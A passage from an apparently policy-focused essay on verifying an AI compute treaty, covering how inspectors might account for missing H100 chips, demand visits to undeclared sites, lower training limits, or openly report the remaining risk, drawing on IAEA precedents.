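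Inspectors should begin further searches with the largest source of error. If that is broken chips, they should look for repair logs and scrap, and if it is resale, they should start with the first buyers of the chips with the missing serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest encouraging whistleblowers. As many as 224,000 chips could be missing, so inspectors would have to explain about 195,000 to be confident that fewer than 29,000 are still missing.

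The treaty should also give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites when the number of chips made does not match the number declared. North Korea refused such a visit, but its refusal gave other governments much clearer grounds for action than a laboratory result did.

Governments could also lower the training limit, so that anyone with hidden chips would have to do more of the training in secret. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cheater can continue training a legal model in secret. The cheater would need about 58,000 H100s for 100 days if the legal limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 84,000 if it is 10²⁵. The lower limit helps, but a cheater with 200,000 hidden chips could train the model under either limit. A lower limit also requires a more accurate count, and governments would be adopting it after finding that their count was not accurate enough.

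The last option is to accept the remainder and state the risk openly. In this example, inspectors would report that up to 224,000 H100s might be missing, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days or 10²⁷ in about 130. In nuclear inspections, the IAEA also acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance. In South Africa, it concentrated on the uranium that could be used in weapons and left the less dangerous discrepancy for later. Chip inspectors could similarly look for missing B200s before missing A100s. They should accept a remainder only for a limited time, because the tolerable number of missing chips will fall.
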